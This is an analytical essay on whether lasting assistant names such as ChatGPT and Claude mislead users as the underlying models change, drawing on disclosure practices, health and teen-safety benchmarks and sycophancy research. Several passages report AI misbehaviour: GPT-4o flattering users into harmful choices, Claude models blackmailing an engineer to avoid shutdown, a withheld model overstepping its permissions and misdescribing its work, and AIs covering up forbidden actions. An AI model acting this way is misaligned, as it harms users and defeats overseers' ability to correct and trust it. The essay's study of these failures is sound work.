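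His remedy was to keep ChatGPT simple for "the 90 percent" and let a "vocal minority of power users" turn on the full list of models in settings. He compared this to Apple's macOS, which keeps advanced controls out of most people's way. The design is reasonable, and it makes the view more modest than its slogan, since anyone who wants a choice can still have one. But Turley's 10% would have been 70 million people. OpenAI had already underestimated this group once, when it kept the old models at launch only for the $200 Pro plan and then discovered how many people on cheaper plans wanted them. People also use a control less when it is on a settings page than when it is on the main screen, whatever they think of it, so a company that moves a choice there can't fairly treat the drop in use as proof that few wanted it.

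OpenAI also has a financial interest in the conclusion. Turley denied that GPT-4o was replaced to cut costs, and the router's early figures support him to some extent, because sending more free users to reasoning models costs more. He also acknowledged that serving old models is expensive, and brought GPT-4o back anyway. Cost seems to have played a larger part in later decisions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the end of the free router as a way to save money that relied on people not checking which model they had. When OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026, it explained that users "prefer faster responses", which are also cheaper to produce. The preference may be real, but when a company saves money by hiding models, its report that customers like them hidden needs support from someone who doesn't share the savings.

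The evidence against the picker does not show that users want the model hidden. People who find a menu tiresome object to making a decision, and a small label under each answer with the model's name would not require one. Defenders of an invisible model therefore need a separate reason to leave out the label. The best reason available is that frequent notices could make people worry about differences that do not affect them, which is the whiplash that TidBITS wanted to avoid. Low use of the picker does not show whether that would happen.

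### The name as a standard of conduct

A deeper defense of the lasting name applies even if users do care which model they are using. A bus route keeps its number when the company changes the vehicle and driver, and this doesn't mislead passengers, because the number identifies the stops and timetable. Similarly, "ChatGPT" or "Claude" might refer to a character or standard of conduct, set out in a published specification, that each new model has to meet. The continuity is then real as long as the models meet it, which can be tested.

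Turley came close to this position in September 2025, when subscribers objected to ChatGPT's switching models on sensitive messages. He wrote, in the statement that Willison reposted, that the goal was "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec", whichever model produced them. OpenAI says the Model Spec "outlines intended behavior for OpenAI's models", so it isn't tied to any one release. The argument fits Claude even better, because Anthropic already uses that name for a character and has published a description of it.

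This account explains how an assistant can persist between conversations even if Chalmers is right that the entity a user talks to does not. It also explains why OpenAI could treat the overly agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 as a failure to meet the standard for ChatGPT and withdraw it. If "ChatGPT" simply meant whatever model OpenAI was running, that model would have been what ChatGPT had become. Turley told Heath something similar, that people can tell whether odd behavior is a bug or intentional because the specification is public.

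It also helps with a tension in his own remarks. When he told Rachitsky that "The model is the product", he meant that a team should improve a model step by step, as it would any software, and he dreamed of doing so daily. Taken literally, the remark would make every new model a new product under an old name, as the critics say. But he saw a difficulty in improving the model "while keeping the personality intact", so he intended something to stay the same, though he also told Heath to expect changes in how GPT-5 felt and behaved over the following weeks and months.

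A specification may not cover what people rely on. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both subject to the Model Spec, yet people who talked to both noticed a strong difference. Two models can each be honest, careful and helpful while one is effusive and the other dry. OpenAI lets users control part of this by choosing a style in settings, which can stay in place when the model changes, but it also removes styles. In March 2026 it dropped one called "Nerdy" and moved everyone who had selected it to the default. A specification would not have helped the woman with the medicines either, because it can require care about drugs without showing which combinations a model will get wrong.

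Most users have never read an assistant's specification, but this matters less when somebody else checks that the model meets it. Few people could state the standard a tablet must meet to be sold as aspirin, yet they can safely rely on the name because of such checks. With ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the standard, trains the model to meet it and does much of the checking. Outsiders can read the Model Spec and test the assistant against it, but they can't see the private conversations in which it might fall short.

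OpenAI also revises the standard. In September 2025 it changed the Model Spec's guidance on how models should refuse, expecting more helpful and transparent answers near the limits of what is safe. The same revision moved some rules to a new top level that developers and users cannot override. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. A bus company can change a route and keep its number if it posts the new stops, and OpenAI does publish and date its revisions. But if every revision preserves the name by definition, OpenAI could never break the promise, because the name would mean whatever the latest text required. To avoid this, defenders of the view have to say which parts of the standard are essential. Honesty toward users is an obvious candidate. If OpenAI removed that requirement, the assistant would no longer be ChatGPT on this account, even if the company kept the name.

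## The view that the name may stay if changes are disclosed

People who hold the middle view accept much of the case against the lasting name, but they think a company can correct users' false assumptions by telling them what it has changed, without changing the name.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, based a version of this view on his principle that companies should offer transparency where they can't offer control. He saw good reasons to abolish model pickers, but he thought people had little reason to trust a company to choose for them, because it would send them to the cheapest model whenever it could. He also asked companies to give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where keeping it running risks catastrophic harm.

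Few withdrawals have met that standard. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in January 2026. Anthropic gave two months' notice before shutting off its Claude 3 models, still less than Newton wanted.

Control mainly helps people who already know that models differ. Someone who has never opened the menu depends on transparency, which helps her only if she is told about changes to something she relies on, and told before she acts on the changed advice.

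### Six forms of disclosure

| Form | Who sees it | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | Anyone who looks at the menu or the label | During use | The model's name |
| Notice in the app or by email | Everyone the company sends it to | Before or at the change | Whatever the company chooses to write |
| Changelog | People who look for it | The same day, weeks later or never | A short description, mostly of improvements |
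| System card | Mainly researchers and journalists | The same day or weeks later | Test results, including worse ones |
| Advance notice of retirement | Users of the old model who hear of it | Usually two weeks to three months ahead | When the old model goes and what replaces it |
| Continued access | Users who select the old version | Until the company retires it | How the old and new answers differ |

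A version label can be only as precise as the company's names for its models. In August 2026, ChatGPT contained two models called GPT-5.6 Sol, so a label with the model's name would have been the same for both. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the July and August versions, and the company could have put the month on the label too.

OpenAI can notify users directly. In August 2025 it added a warning about overuse to ChatGPT. In September 2026, according to its release notes, it emailed subscribers about a planned cut to the usage limits for ChatGPT Work and Codex on one of the Pro plans. But it mostly announces changes in a model's behavior in blog posts and changelogs, where some entries give almost no detail. On 5 November 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated GPT-4o mini, and for which users.

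A company may announce a change before it publishes measurements of its effects. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and announced it that day. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

Continued access to an old version lets a user put her own question to both versions, which an announcement can't do. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in the menu as a separate option when it released GPT-6, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*. But this was the August version of Sol, and a subscriber who had preferred the July version could not get it back in Chat. Access also ends when OpenAI retires a model. In May 2026 it gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days' notice and users of o3, an older reasoning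 model, 90 days' notice.

### Why developers can fix a version

Software developers have long had more control, because they can request a dated version of a model and keep using it until the company retires it. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) contrasts this with using an *alias*, a name that the company can redirect to a newer model. OpenAI promises developers six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it may give only two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

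Developers need a fixed model because they test their software against a particular one, and a new one can break it. They also write their own system prompts, so keeping the same model preserves most of what their customers experience. In ChatGPT, OpenAI also controls the system prompt, memory and tools, so it could change the assistant considerably without changing the model. Money is probably another reason, since developers pay for what they use, which helps cover the cost of running an old model, while subscribers pay the same fee whichever model they pick.

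OpenAI also has a safety reason for moving everyone in the app to a new version together. If it discovers a serious fault, it can withdraw the faulty version from all of them at once, whereas users who had pinned that version would keep it. This is a good reason for OpenAI to be able to end access in an emergency, but a weaker reason for refusing to let people stay on last month's version when the company has only adjusted the tone.

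Even developers can't always be sure that the model behind a name will stay the same. Digital Matters checked the companies' documentation in October 2026 and found that OpenAI listed a single name for each GPT-6 model, with no dated version, and did not state whether the model behind it could change. Anthropic has also dropped dates from its newer names, but it states that the model behind each name stays the same, so developers can rely on that commitment without a date in the name.

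### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its changelog listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive and better at steering conversations toward productive outcomes.

Users found that ChatGPT praised almost anything. One person reported on Reddit that it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae (2026). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them.

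By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It rewrote the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Sycophancy* is the usual term for this tendency to flatter and agree. Willison (2025) had called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed a second, much fuller one on 2 May, comparing it to a good postmortem after a service outage.

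The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how the company trains an update. The model answers sample prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

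OpenAI had reviewed the model before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI released the model based on the favorable results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

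OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would block releases over behavior problems, as it could for other safety risks. The company had realized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

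A fuller announcement on 25 April would have helped less than this promise suggests. OpenAI had not measured how flattering the model was, so it could have reported little beyond its testers' unease. People who had asked for advice that weekend needed to hear from the company afterwards. Someone who asked on Saturday whether she could stop her medicine would have learned of the fault only if she saw OpenAI's posts or the news.

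Giving users some control over updates would have protected more people. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple changelog before each update and the option to defer or decline it. Anyone who had put this update off for a week would have missed the flattering version. Faults stay hidden for longer if nobody tries a new model first, but the first users can be volunteers. OpenAI said in its second post that it planned to recruit some for certain updates.

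OpenAI has kept its promise unevenly. About a month after making it, the company deployed a version of o4-mini but recorded only that version's withdrawal in its model release notes. It deliberately cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 and listed the change more than three weeks late. OpenAI could reply that thinking time is a setting and not a model update, but it had also promised to try to communicate subtle changes that meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT.

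OpenAI has announced most retunings of its Instant models but has seldom disclosed their drawbacks. When it updated ChatGPT's voice feature in June 2025, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling advertisements or music. By contrast, its announcements of the Instant retunings of February, March and May 2026 describe only improvements in the answers.

### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026

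On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the version of GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the company told users in its release notes that it wanted more concise answers and less excessive flattery. The update applied to the Free and Go plans and to people using ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only after using up their GPT-6 messages. The update is good evidence that free users had received GPT-6 Luna as announced, and that the help page still listing GPT-5.6 Luna for them in December was out of date.

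The same day, OpenAI published an addendum to the model's system card. Infobae reports these results from it:

| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, OpenAI's test on health questions | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
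| Average answer length in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six measures OpenAI used, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

Most of the declines in the health scores are modest. OpenAI adjusts the main HealthBench score for length, so the shorter answers alone should not explain that drop. On MentalHealthBench, the two versions' scores differ by 3.05 points. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's standard error was similar, the difference is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

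The update may still have been good for many users, since it reduced flattery, and someone with a bad plan may benefit more from a frank answer than from a slightly more accurate one. But people who ask about their health might well want to know that the update also increased factual errors. When errors fell in August, OpenAI reported in its public announcement that answers with at least one error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. When errors rose in October, OpenAI showed the increase in a chart in the addendum, without giving the numbers in the text.

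A free user would have had trouble finding any of this. The model was called GPT-6 Luna before and after the update, so a version label would not have changed. OpenAI keeps separate changelogs for ChatGPT and for its models. At the end of October, the ChatGPT changelog had an entry for the 29th about larger allowances on the Pro and Business plans, but nothing about Luna. The note about shorter answers was presumably in the model changelog. The addendum was on a third site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, among the system cards.

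OpenAI disclosed the change promptly, including results unfavorable to itself, which is enough to refute a charge of concealment. But the disclosure did much less to correct the beliefs of people who relied on ChatGPT for health advice, since few of them would think to read an addendum to a system card. The middle view is therefore too vague if it requires only that users be able to learn what changed.

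### What warning labels do

OpenAI could instead have put the relevant fact on the screen. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment on disclosing flattery this way. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a dated version available to developers, and the researchers had instructed it to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified.

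One group saw no label. The other three groups saw a banner above the whole conversation. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong". The third gave the same warning and added a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and felt just as understood. They were not reliably more willing to apologize or make amends.

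The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The margins of error for the belief that they were right extend to about 0.2, so the results rule out a large protective effect but not a small one.

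A version label resembles the plain AI label, since both state a fact without explaining what to do about it. A user could learn more from a version label, because she may not know that her model has changed, whereas the participants presumably already knew they were talking to AI. But if an explicit warning about a chatbot's conduct barely weakens its influence, a model number is unlikely to weaken it more.

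The result applies less well to notices about accuracy. A person who has quarreled with a friend can't easily look up who was right, but the woman with the medicines can ask her pharmacist. A notice that prompted her to ask would protect her even if she still found the assistant persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that kind of notice, or people who had used one assistant for a long time.

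Their experiment also separates two complaints that critics of the lasting name tend to combine, that users are misled and that flattery influences them. The warnings partly corrected what people believed about the chatbot, so a company that displayed one would mislead its users less, but the flattery would still influence them. To reduce that harm, the company has to change the model, as OpenAI set out to do with GPT-6 Luna on 29 October.

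### Objections to relying on notices

Few people are likely to read a changelog. The Decoder observed in August 2026 that users had largely ignored even the model switcher on their screens. But those who do read a changelog can tell others what changed. Infobae and Tom's Guide reported on the Luna update for a general audience, and doctors or consumer groups could do the same for the people they advise. All of them depend on the company to publish results as well as general descriptions.

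Frequent notices can tire people, and those who have dismissed ten notices about improved tone may also dismiss one about medicines. OpenAI's model release notes have five entries between 3 and 18 March 2026, and a notice for each would have been too many. But the default on the free plan changed only three times between August and the end of October, twice to a new model and once through the Luna retuning. One notice a month seems bearable, and OpenAI could send fewer by announcing only changes above a certain size. It would have an incentive to set that threshold too high, so it should publish the threshold in advance.

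The objection that a version number gives no information about values is harder to answer. A specification gives more. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human autonomy. The company removed most of the detailed guidance on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". But the Model Spec states only what OpenAI intends, and anyone who relied on it during the weekend in April 2025 when ChatGPT flattered its users would have been wrong about how the assistant behaved.

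### What an informative notice would contain

An informative notice would describe behavior, compare the new version with the old one, and include what had become worse. For the Luna update, OpenAI might have written:

> On 29 October we changed the model that answers you on the Free and Go plans. The new model's answers are about 12% shorter, and we have trained it to flatter you less. In our tests it made more factual errors than the old one and did worse on health questions. If you have stopped checking what it tells you about medicines, we ask you to start checking again.

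OpenAI could have written all of this from what it published that day. It has become better at measuring such changes since it first retuned GPT-4o. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card of 7 October, has sections on health, factual errors, deceptive interactions with users and cases that users had flagged.

The woman with the medicines would also need the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed, broken down by subject. OpenAI could make a similar comparison for some values. It could state how often each version contradicts a user who is wrong or supports a plan that experts consider dangerous, and show both versions' answers to the same question. Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, reported that the Luna release note had no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery.

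Timing and wording could also make a notice easier to act on. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people assume the risk applies to others. A notice shown when someone first asks about a medicine after the update would be harder to dismiss in that way than one shown to everyone at login.

The right comparison also depends on when a person last used the assistant. A free user who last used ChatGPT in September and returned in November would have moved from GPT-5.6 Luna to a model that made fewer factual errors, while one who last used it in mid-October would have moved to a model that made more errors than the one they had been using. OpenAI could in principle word the notice differently for each of them if they were logged in. People who use ChatGPT without an account could be shown only a general notice.

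## How far behavior and values change when the model is replaced

A lasting name can mislead users about an assistant's character only if the character changes. Researchers have measured such changes since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks and got markedly different answers to some.

A new model can differ from the old one in ability, tone or values. Ability is what the assistant gets right, and tone is how warm, brief or cheerful it sounds. Users can observe its values only in what it refuses to do, whose wishes it follows when the user and the company disagree, and how it treats a person in distress. The three overlap. If an assistant chats on cheerfully with a suicidal user, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it missed the danger or its training favored a pleasant conversation over the user's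 safety.

### Ability can fall as well as rise

Most people expect a new model to be more capable, and usually it is. But the default models on ChatGPT's free plan have not improved at everything. Two of OpenAI's health tests, both scored out of 100, give these results:

| Default on the free plan in 2026 | HealthBench (general health) | HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) |
|---|---|---|
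| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | 50.4 | 48.2 |

OpenAI published the first two rows in its August system card, and Infobae reported the third. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different system cards because it revises its tests and graders, so the drop of about three points in the middle column may be partly due to those revisions. If the scores are taken at face value, ChatGPT became steadily more useful to a nurse with a clinical question. For a patient, it improved in August and then fell below its spring level. The retuning of 29 October lowered both scores again.

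### A clinical test of GPT-4o and two later models

Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o said that its successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model from the generation between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5-mini, a small GPT-5 model.

A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The other six resembled conversations with an AI companion, and included an attempt at romance and a teenager looking for a friend. Over ten messages, the user disclosed a problem, pressed for advice, grew more attached to the assistant, and then brought up a new problem before the conversation settled. All three models received the same messages and the same short system prompt, which asked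 for warmth and honesty about the assistant's limits. Each model went through every script five times, for a total of 70 conversations per model and 2,100 answers across all three.

Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, following a written rubric and taking the earlier messages into account. "Crisis detection" meant noticing signs of danger and responding to them properly. "Advice safety" meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving to professionals what belongs to them. "Boundary safety" meant keeping a suitable distance between an AI and a person. The average scores were:

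| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

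The last column comes from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the conversations by score and checks whether one model's conversations tend to rank higher than another's. A small p means chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. Empathy did not detectably change on this test. The later models were better at noticing danger and worse at holding back advice. The weighted total hardly moved because its two most heavily weighted parts shifted in opposite directions, so a company that tracked only the total would have missed both shifts.

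The averages also hide differences between the models in particular conversations. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognize the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree comes to depend on the assistant, and by the eighth answer GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. GPT-4o did better with a user who suffered panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

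Failing to find a difference in empathy doesn't prove there was none. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts GPT-5-mini's average score between 0.13 points below GPT-4o's and 0.33 points above it, so a large loss of empathy, as this rubric defines it, is unlikely. The newer models scored slightly higher in the mental-health scripts. But every model had a median of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for an exceptionally empathetic model to score higher.

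The scoring is the weakest part of the study. Keeman and Keeman used a tool made by Keido Labs, which the first author founded, and they had not yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings. They also acknowledge that language models used as judges can favor apologetic or safe-sounding phrasing over substance.

The choice of models also makes the study weaker evidence about the exact change that upset users of GPT-4o. The researchers accessed the models through the API, not through ChatGPT. They name the older model only as GPT-4o, and if they used a fixed release, it predated the retunings of 2025. They describe GPT-5-mini as the default on the free plan, but GPT-5.2 Instant had become that default in December 2025, and most protesters had been paying subscribers. The study is still good evidence that models from one company can differ in how they handle a crisis while sounding equally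 sympathetic.

### Noticing a change and misreading it

If the scores are roughly right, many users noticed a real change but misread it. Someone who found the newer models cold might have concluded that they cared less about people in trouble, when they were quicker to spot the trouble. That user would have had no particular reason to become warier of the models' advice, which had become riskier. So even users who notice a change may misjudge when to trust a model more or less.

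Keeman and Keeman suggest two reasons for the mistake. First, people remember the high points of an experience better than its average, and GPT-4o's answers varied more, so it may have produced more moments of striking sympathy. The evidence is thin. The difference in variation was large for crisis detection but small for empathy, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, yet o4-mini did not gain a following. The researchers attribute this to few people having talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves the explanation untested. Second, they suggest that GPT-4o's steady refusal to go beyond its competence felt like care, as a therapist's firm limits can. This is plausible, but it is also a guess because they studied no users.

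A simpler explanation is that people were describing tone. Users who called the new model less empathetic may have meant that it was less effusive, and they could have been right about that. None of the six dimensions measures praise, jokes, emoji or answer length, and OpenAI received enough complaints about warmth to add controls for it.

Keeman and Keeman report that GPT-4o consistently recommended talking to a doctor when someone asked about stopping a medication. But the flattering April 2025 version, also called GPT-4o, reportedly supported one user's decision to stop, so a test of either version would have been a poor guide to the other's behavior.

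### Teenagers and people in distress

OpenAI's tests cover some of the same topics for models that did run in ChatGPT, and they show both improvement and decline. The default model handled distress much better after the update of 3 October 2025, which OpenAI worked on with more than 170 mental-health experts. Ten months later, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users and did significantly worse on a test in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and tries to draw it into unsafe answers about self-harm. The two models did about equally well on the parallel tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

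OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in bad answers in a trial with real users. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Trials with real users are better evidence about ordinary use, but dangerous conversations are rare, so a limited trial can easily miss a change in how a model handles them.

In October 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 as building on the safety advances of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, and as harder to trick than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Free users, however, moved from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, and in the system card for that update, OpenAI reported lower scores for the new Luna on its tests for users under 18. On sexual content, the score fell from 0.984 to 0.904.

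If that score is the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's similar tests, the share of unacceptable ones rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. These rates don't measure how often a teenager who brought up sex with ChatGPT would get an improper answer, because when OpenAI introduced the tests in August, it built them from some of the hardest cases in real conversations, including attempts to manipulate the model. OpenAI also runs its tests of prohibited content without the app's filters, and it adds protections for accounts it believes belong to minors. The filters may have caught most of the failures. Even so, the new model was less reliable at keeping to a limit that OpenAI sets more strictly for teenagers than for adults, and what an assistant will write for a child is a matter of values on almost any definition.

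OpenAI says its larger model, GPT-6 Astra, moved the other way, applying its limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. By the company's own account, then, one of the models offered as ChatGPT that autumn had become stricter with teenagers, while another, the default for users who didn't pay, had become laxer.

An outside test of ChatGPT also found a decline, though after a somewhat different change. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra rules and controls for accounts it takes to be a minor's. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organization, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Child psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT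 for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of such cases before the launch and 23% after. Referrals to a doctor or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

Some answers had improved. ChatGPT now declined to give one test account a minimum number of calories, and it recognized that another, whose user reported nearly fainting after a purge, was in physical danger. The test can't separate the effects of the new rules from those of the new models, because OpenAI replaced the default models in the same month. The distinction matters little to a parent, since either way the app on the child's phone had the same name and recommended a hotline less often. Common Sense Media published its findings on 7 October. Free users began moving to GPT-6 Luna the next day, so the best independent evidence available to them was about a model that was already being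 replaced.

### Whether a constant specification keeps values constant

OpenAI had issued a more protective version of its rules for under-18s along with ChatGPT for Teens, yet hotline referrals dropped, which made the assistant's conduct less protective in that respect. This is awkward for defenders of the view that the assistant's name refers to a published standard.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how far training gets a model to meet such a standard. Its researchers put models in charge of tasks in fictional test scenarios and gave them a chance to protect themselves or their goals by unethical means. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's short summary of the work, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every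 Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

That is among the largest measured changes in conduct between models with the same assistant name. It was an improvement, and someone who used Claude only for conversation would probably never have noticed it. Anthropic did not want Claude to blackmail people before the change either, but its later training was better at producing the behavior it intended.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the Claude 4 models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Given tools and an inbox, the models fell back on habits learned from general text, probably including science fiction about rogue machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at a high rate when the AI in the story was named Claude, and considerably more often when it had another name. The training had tied good conduct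 partly to the name Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases averaged over three scenarios:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- A set of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice also brought the rate to about 1%, with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set.

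The third remedy matters most for the lasting name because its training differed so much from the test. A model trained to advise people well also behaved better when it faced temptation itself. It also improved more on a broader assessment of misconduct than models trained on near-copies of the test. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further series, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later stages of training. Something like a transferable character therefore seems at least partly possible.

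The same work shows how a test can make two models look more alike than they are. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios, had a rate of zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model can know the character that its specification describes without fully adopting it.

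Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what goes on inside models and had spent part of the year investigating why Claude had attacked real computer systems and why AI systems had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

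The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly. Their successes came from particular methods, tested on older and mostly smaller models with a limited set of scenarios. Lindsey offers a general judgment rather than an experiment, but it covers newer models and failures outside the laboratory. Given both accounts, it is unsafe to assume that a new Claude model has the same values as the old one just because Anthropic trained both on the same constitution. Anthropic has to test each model, and testing is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read that reasoning for signs of trouble have less to examine.

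A company can still enforce a standard by holding back a model that fails to meet it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, citing AFP, reports that the company's head of safety systems found that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions and did not properly describe to users the work it had done. Had OpenAI released it, people would have been using a less trustworthy assistant under the usual name.

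### Who chooses the tests

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the models, and different tests can give opposite results. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk situations. But Thanh Niên reported that AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, found that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Both findings can be true, since a model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably and still overstep its instructions when it works on its own. A user who knows only one of the findings could wrongly assume that the model changed the same way in both situations.

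The tests also concentrate on extreme cases, which is sensible for preventing disasters but leaves out most of what people ask. We can learn little from blackmail rates about whether Claude would give someone thinking of leaving her husband the same advice in October as in May, or describe a disputed political question the same way. An assistant could pass every safety test in both months and still lean toward different answers to these questions.

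None of the tests reproduces a long relationship. Keeman and Keeman's scripts end after ten messages, and their simulated users follow the script whatever the model replies. OpenAI's simulated users react to the replies but have no history with the model. Many of the people who missed GPT-4o had talked to it for months, and ChatGPT had stored facts about them that shaped its answers. Those stored facts and a chosen style might make a new model feel more familiar than the tests suggest, and might also make a small change in its judgment harder to detect.

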